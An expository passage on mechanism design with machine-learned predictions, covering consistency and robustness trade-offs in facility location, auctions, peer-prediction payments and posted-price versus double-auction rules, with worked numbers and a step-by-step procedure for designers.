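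A mediator can sometimes use a prediction without weakening its worst-case guarantee. Suppose people live along a single road and the mediator wants to choose a place that minimises the longest distance anyone travels. It can choose the predicted best place if that lies between the two outermost people, and otherwise the location of whichever of those two is nearer to the prediction. If the prediction is correct, the result is optimal. If it is wrong, the longest distance is at most twice the minimum, and no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee less, even if it ignores the prediction. When people's locations vary in two dimensions, the same approach raises the worst-case ratio from 2 to 2.41.

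People stay honest under all these rules because the mediator fixes its prediction before they report. If it based the prediction on their earlier reports, they could gain by distorting those reports, like the buyer who refused a good price to get a better one.

### Predictions that help and predictions that don't

Whether a mediator can have both properties also depends on what it predicts. In *Auctions with Price Predictions*, Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026) study a seller who has an unlimited supply of a product, such as software licences, and a prediction of the single price that would earn the most.

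No honest auction can offer both properties here without using randomness. Suppose there are two buyers, the predicted price is 1,000 dollars, and the seller wants at least half of the best revenue whenever the prediction is right. The prediction is right if either buyer would pay 1,000 and the other 1. The seller must then ask the higher bidder for at least 499, since the other pays at most 1. In an honest auction, a buyer's own bid never affects the price they are offered, so the seller must also ask each buyer for at least 499 when both would pay only 1, and earns nothing because both refuse.

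Chance solves the problem. The seller posts the predicted price with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise runs an auction that needs no prediction. With two buyers, this fallback can offer each of them the other's bid as a price. If $\alpha=0.8$, the seller earns at least 80% of the best revenue when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the seller still earns at least 10% of what the best price that both buyers would accept could earn. In general, if $c$ and $r$ are the two guaranteed fractions,

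$$c+\lambda_n r\le 1,$$

where $\lambda_n$ is 2 for two buyers and rises to about 2.42 for large numbers. Prasad and colleagues prove that no honest auction can beat this limit, however cleverly it uses the predicted price.

A prediction of every buyer's value is more useful. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lu and co-authors that such predictions allow full consistency and a fixed level of robustness. But these predictions are much harder to obtain, especially for new or anonymous buyers. By contrast, the number of past markets needed to learn a good common price grows only with the logarithm of the number of buyers.

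More detail doesn't always help, though. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) considers a planner who wants to give one item to whoever values it most but can identify that person only by imposing a burden, such as a queue or paperwork. If the item is worth 100 to Ann and 90 to Ben, Ann may have to put up with 90 worth of queueing to outlast Ben, which leaves her only 10. Even if the planner knows that the highest value is exactly 100, the planner still has to find out whose value it is. The fraction of that 100 that can be guaranteed by any rule that gives people no reason to lie shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

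If the planner can predict *who* values the item most, it can offer that person the item without making them queue. Goldner and colleagues build a rule that guarantees a fixed fraction of the highest value when this prediction is right, and a fixed fraction of what the best lottery that people must queue to enter would achieve when it is wrong. The fractions they can prove are small (about 1/1,700 of what the best lottery achieves, for their rule without predictions), so the result is better evidence about what to predict than about which rule to adopt.

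### When small errors do great damage

Consistency and robustness describe how a rule performs when predictions are perfect and when they are terrible, but most predictions are slightly wrong. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) show that a rule with the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness can be *brittle*, meaning that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reduce its performance to the worst-case level.

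One of their examples is a search along a straight road for an object that could be in either direction. The searcher walks back and forth, making each trip twice as long as the last, with one trip planned to end exactly at the predicted spot. The searcher walks at most 3 times the direct distance if the prediction is right, and at most 9 times however wrong it is. But if the prediction is 1,000 metres and the object is at 1,001, the searcher turns back one metre short and walks about 9 times the direct distance.

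The searcher can fix this by aiming a random distance beyond the prediction. With a moderate amount of randomness, the average distance walked is at most 4 times the direct distance when the prediction is exact and about 4.2 times when it is 1% too short. Randomness makes the search somewhat longer when the prediction is exact, which hardly ever happens, but much shorter in the usual case.

Prices can also be sensitive to small prediction errors. If a mediator predicts that an item is worth 400 dollars to a buyer and posts that price, it loses the sale when the true value is 399. Prasad and colleagues handle this in their auctions with random discounts from the predicted price. Tolerance for overestimates then counts toward the same total of 1 that limits $c+\lambda_n r$, so a seller has to give up some consistency or robustness to get it.

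### Relaxing precautions as data arrive

The rules so far use a fixed level of trust in the predictions. The mechanism in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large safety margin and reduces it as it learns.

In one example, two people label pictures as cats or tigers, which are equally common. Looking at a picture properly takes effort worth 10 cents. The mediator doesn't know the right answers, so it pays each person $s$ dollars if their labels agree and charges each $s$ dollars if they don't. If both look properly and report honestly, and each is right with probability $a$, each earns $s(2a-1)^2$ dollars on average.

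With 90% accuracy, a stake of 5/32 of a dollar, about 16 cents, exactly covers each person's 10 cents of effort. But if accuracy is really 80%, this stake earns each person less than 6 cents, and looking is no longer worth the effort. A stake of 1 dollar makes looking worthwhile at any accuracy above about 66%, but at 90% it pays each person 64 cents. The extra 54 cents protects the mediator against a wrong estimate of people's accuracy.

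As the mediator learns more, it needs less insurance. Once it is confident that accuracy is at least 80%, it can lower the stake to 28 cents, and at 85% to 20 cents. Han and colleagues turn this into a general method:

1. Check early reports against answers from an outside expert, until the estimate is good enough for the next step.
2. Estimate how one person's reports relate to another's, and consider every pattern within a certain distance of the estimate possible.
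3. Set payments that keep honesty best under all those patterns.
4. Keep the payments fixed for a period, then estimate again with a smaller distance. Each period is twice as long as the one before.

The expert is necessary because no payment scheme that only compares people's reports can keep them honest under every possible pattern. Honesty remains the best strategy throughout with a high probability, which the designer chooses. With $N$ people and $T$ tasks, the total overpayment grows roughly as $N\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the average overpayment per task. Han and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. In 1,000 simulated runs of a million tasks each, honesty was always the best strategy, though about 100,000 tasks in each run needed an expert's answer.

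The method also makes some strong assumptions. Honesty is best only for someone who expects the other person to be honest. If both always answered "cat", they would collect the full stake without looking at anything. People must also have stable skills and care only about the current payment. Someone who thought ahead might give wrong answers on purpose to keep the stakes high, although the safety margin can allow for a few such answers.

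Han and colleagues note that a seller in a second-price auction doesn't have this problem, because bidders stay honest even if the seller chooses a bad minimum price. A mediator that posts prices to traders who come only once doesn't need an expert or a safety margin either.

### Posted price or double auction

Suppose a mediator has to choose between the two main rules for the running trade. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each pair consists either of two traders who play the equilibrium or of two level 1 traders. The posted price creates an average gain of 1/8 with both kinds of pair, because answering it takes no skill. The double auction creates 9/64 with equilibrium pairs and 1/12 with level 1 pairs. If $x$ is the share of level 1 pairs, the auction is better when

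$$\frac{9}{64}(1-x)+\frac{1}{12}x>\frac18.$$

Multiplying by 192 gives $27-11x>24$, so the auction does better only if fewer than 3/11 of pairs, about 27%, are level 1. It gains 9.38 dollars on each equilibrium pair and loses 25 dollars on each level 1 pair.

A mediator that knows nothing about $x$ and wants the best guarantee should post the price. If it instead wants to minimise its largest regret relative to the better of the two rules, it should use the auction with probability $a$. Its regret is then $9.375(1-a)$ dollars if all pairs play the equilibrium and $25a$ dollars if all are level 1. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $a=3/11$. The earlier calculation also gave $3/11$ because both balance the same gain against the same loss.

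| Rule | All equilibrium | All level 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | 75.00 | 75.00 | 9.38 |
| Auction with probability 3/11 | 77.56 | 68.18 | 6.82 |
| Auction | 84.38 | 50.00 | 25.00 |

The mixture lowers the largest regret by only 2.56 dollars, but it lowers the guarantee by 6.82 dollars. A better reason to use the auction some of the time is to learn how people bid in it.

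Suppose the mediator runs a trial with 10 pairs and finds that 2 are level 1. If the true share were also 20%, the auction would create 77.50 dollars, more than the posted price would. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true share is about 51%, meaning that if the true share were that high, a trial of this size would find two or fewer level 1 pairs only 5% of the time. At 51%, the auction would create only about 67 dollars, less than the posted price would, so the mediator should keep the posted price.

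If 10 pairs out of 100 are level 1, the upper bound on the level 1 share is about 0.16. Even at that share, the auction creates almost 79 dollars, so the mediator can switch. It could still switch if up to 19 of the 100 pairs were level 1, but with only 10 pairs, none could be.

Counting level 1 pairs is hard because a bid doesn't reveal what the item is worth to the bidder. In the trial, the mediator could set what each item is worth to each trader, as experimenters do. Or it could count completed trades in real auctions. Equilibrium pairs trade 28% of the time and level 1 pairs 12.5%, so at the break-even share about 24% of pairs would trade. Telling 24% from 28% would take several hundred auctions, and the calculation works only if there are no other kinds of trader.

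The break-even share of level 1 traders changes little if traders meet at random instead of meeting only their own type. If equilibrium traders keep bidding as before, a mixed pair creates about 68 dollars and the break-even share is 29%. A badly chosen price matters more. A price that is 60 dollars off creates 72 dollars instead of 75, which raises the break-even share to 36%. A mediator that is unsure of its price should improve it before considering the auction, because that takes less data and nobody has to learn a new game.

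### A procedure for designers

A designer should begin with the assumptions that do least harm if they are false, and add others only when there is something to gain:

1. Assume that people know what a deal is worth to them, and look for a rule under which each can see their best answer without predicting anyone else's. A posted price does this for a trade. For a shared budget, the median at least makes honesty the best strategy.
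2. Estimate roughly what people's values are, starting with the medians. A mistake here loses some good deals, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to lie.
3. Work out how much a stronger assumption could add, and how often it would have to be true. In the running trade, the answers are 9.38 dollars per pair and 73% of pairs.
4. Test the assumption by running the new rule with similar people, and give them time to adjust. Adopt the rule only if it still comes out ahead when the share of people who break the assumption is at its upper bound.

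In some disputes, such as a lawsuit where each side's evidence affects what the other can expect, the first step may be impossible because no useful rule works whatever people believe. The mediator can then give advice instead of binding the parties, or ask both sides to agree to a rule before they know how it will treat them.

The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm or when nobody can undo it. A 95% bound may be enough for a marketplace that can change its rules next week, but it seems too weak for settlements that people can't reopen.

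A few protections should stay in place however good the predictions become. Everyone should be able to avoid a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. The mediator should keep reports confidential, explain its rules, and never use a person's honest answer to give them worse terms later. It should also check the average result for each side, because the total can rise even when one side loses. A mediator with good evidence can reasonably give up strategy-proofness to use the double auction, but these protections are different because the people who would lose them are often not the ones who would gain from a better prediction. In the salt example, the supplier keeps the right to refuse under every rule the town considers, and the town's guess affects only which of those rules it chooses.

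The designer should also decide in advance when to fall back on the simple rule. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that a system can't observe the true error of its prediction when it has to act, so it needs timely signals, limits on what it may do, or a reversible fallback. For the double auction, the mediator could return to the posted price if fewer than 24% of pairs traded over several hundred auctions, if a widely used bargaining agent changed version, or if any of its tests for drift failed. The change should apply only to new cases, so that nobody's bid falls under rules they hadn't seen. The mediator should resume the auction only after collecting as much new evidence as it needed to adopt it the first time.

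Predictions from language models need the same caution. Zhao and colleagues stress that existing guarantees don't automatically extend to them and that each use needs its own model and proof. Without these, a mediator can let a language model suggest which of several safe rules to use, but shouldn't let it decide when the protections apply. A mediator that handles five boundary disputes a year will never collect enough evidence for the later steps, so it should choose a simple rule that it can keep using.
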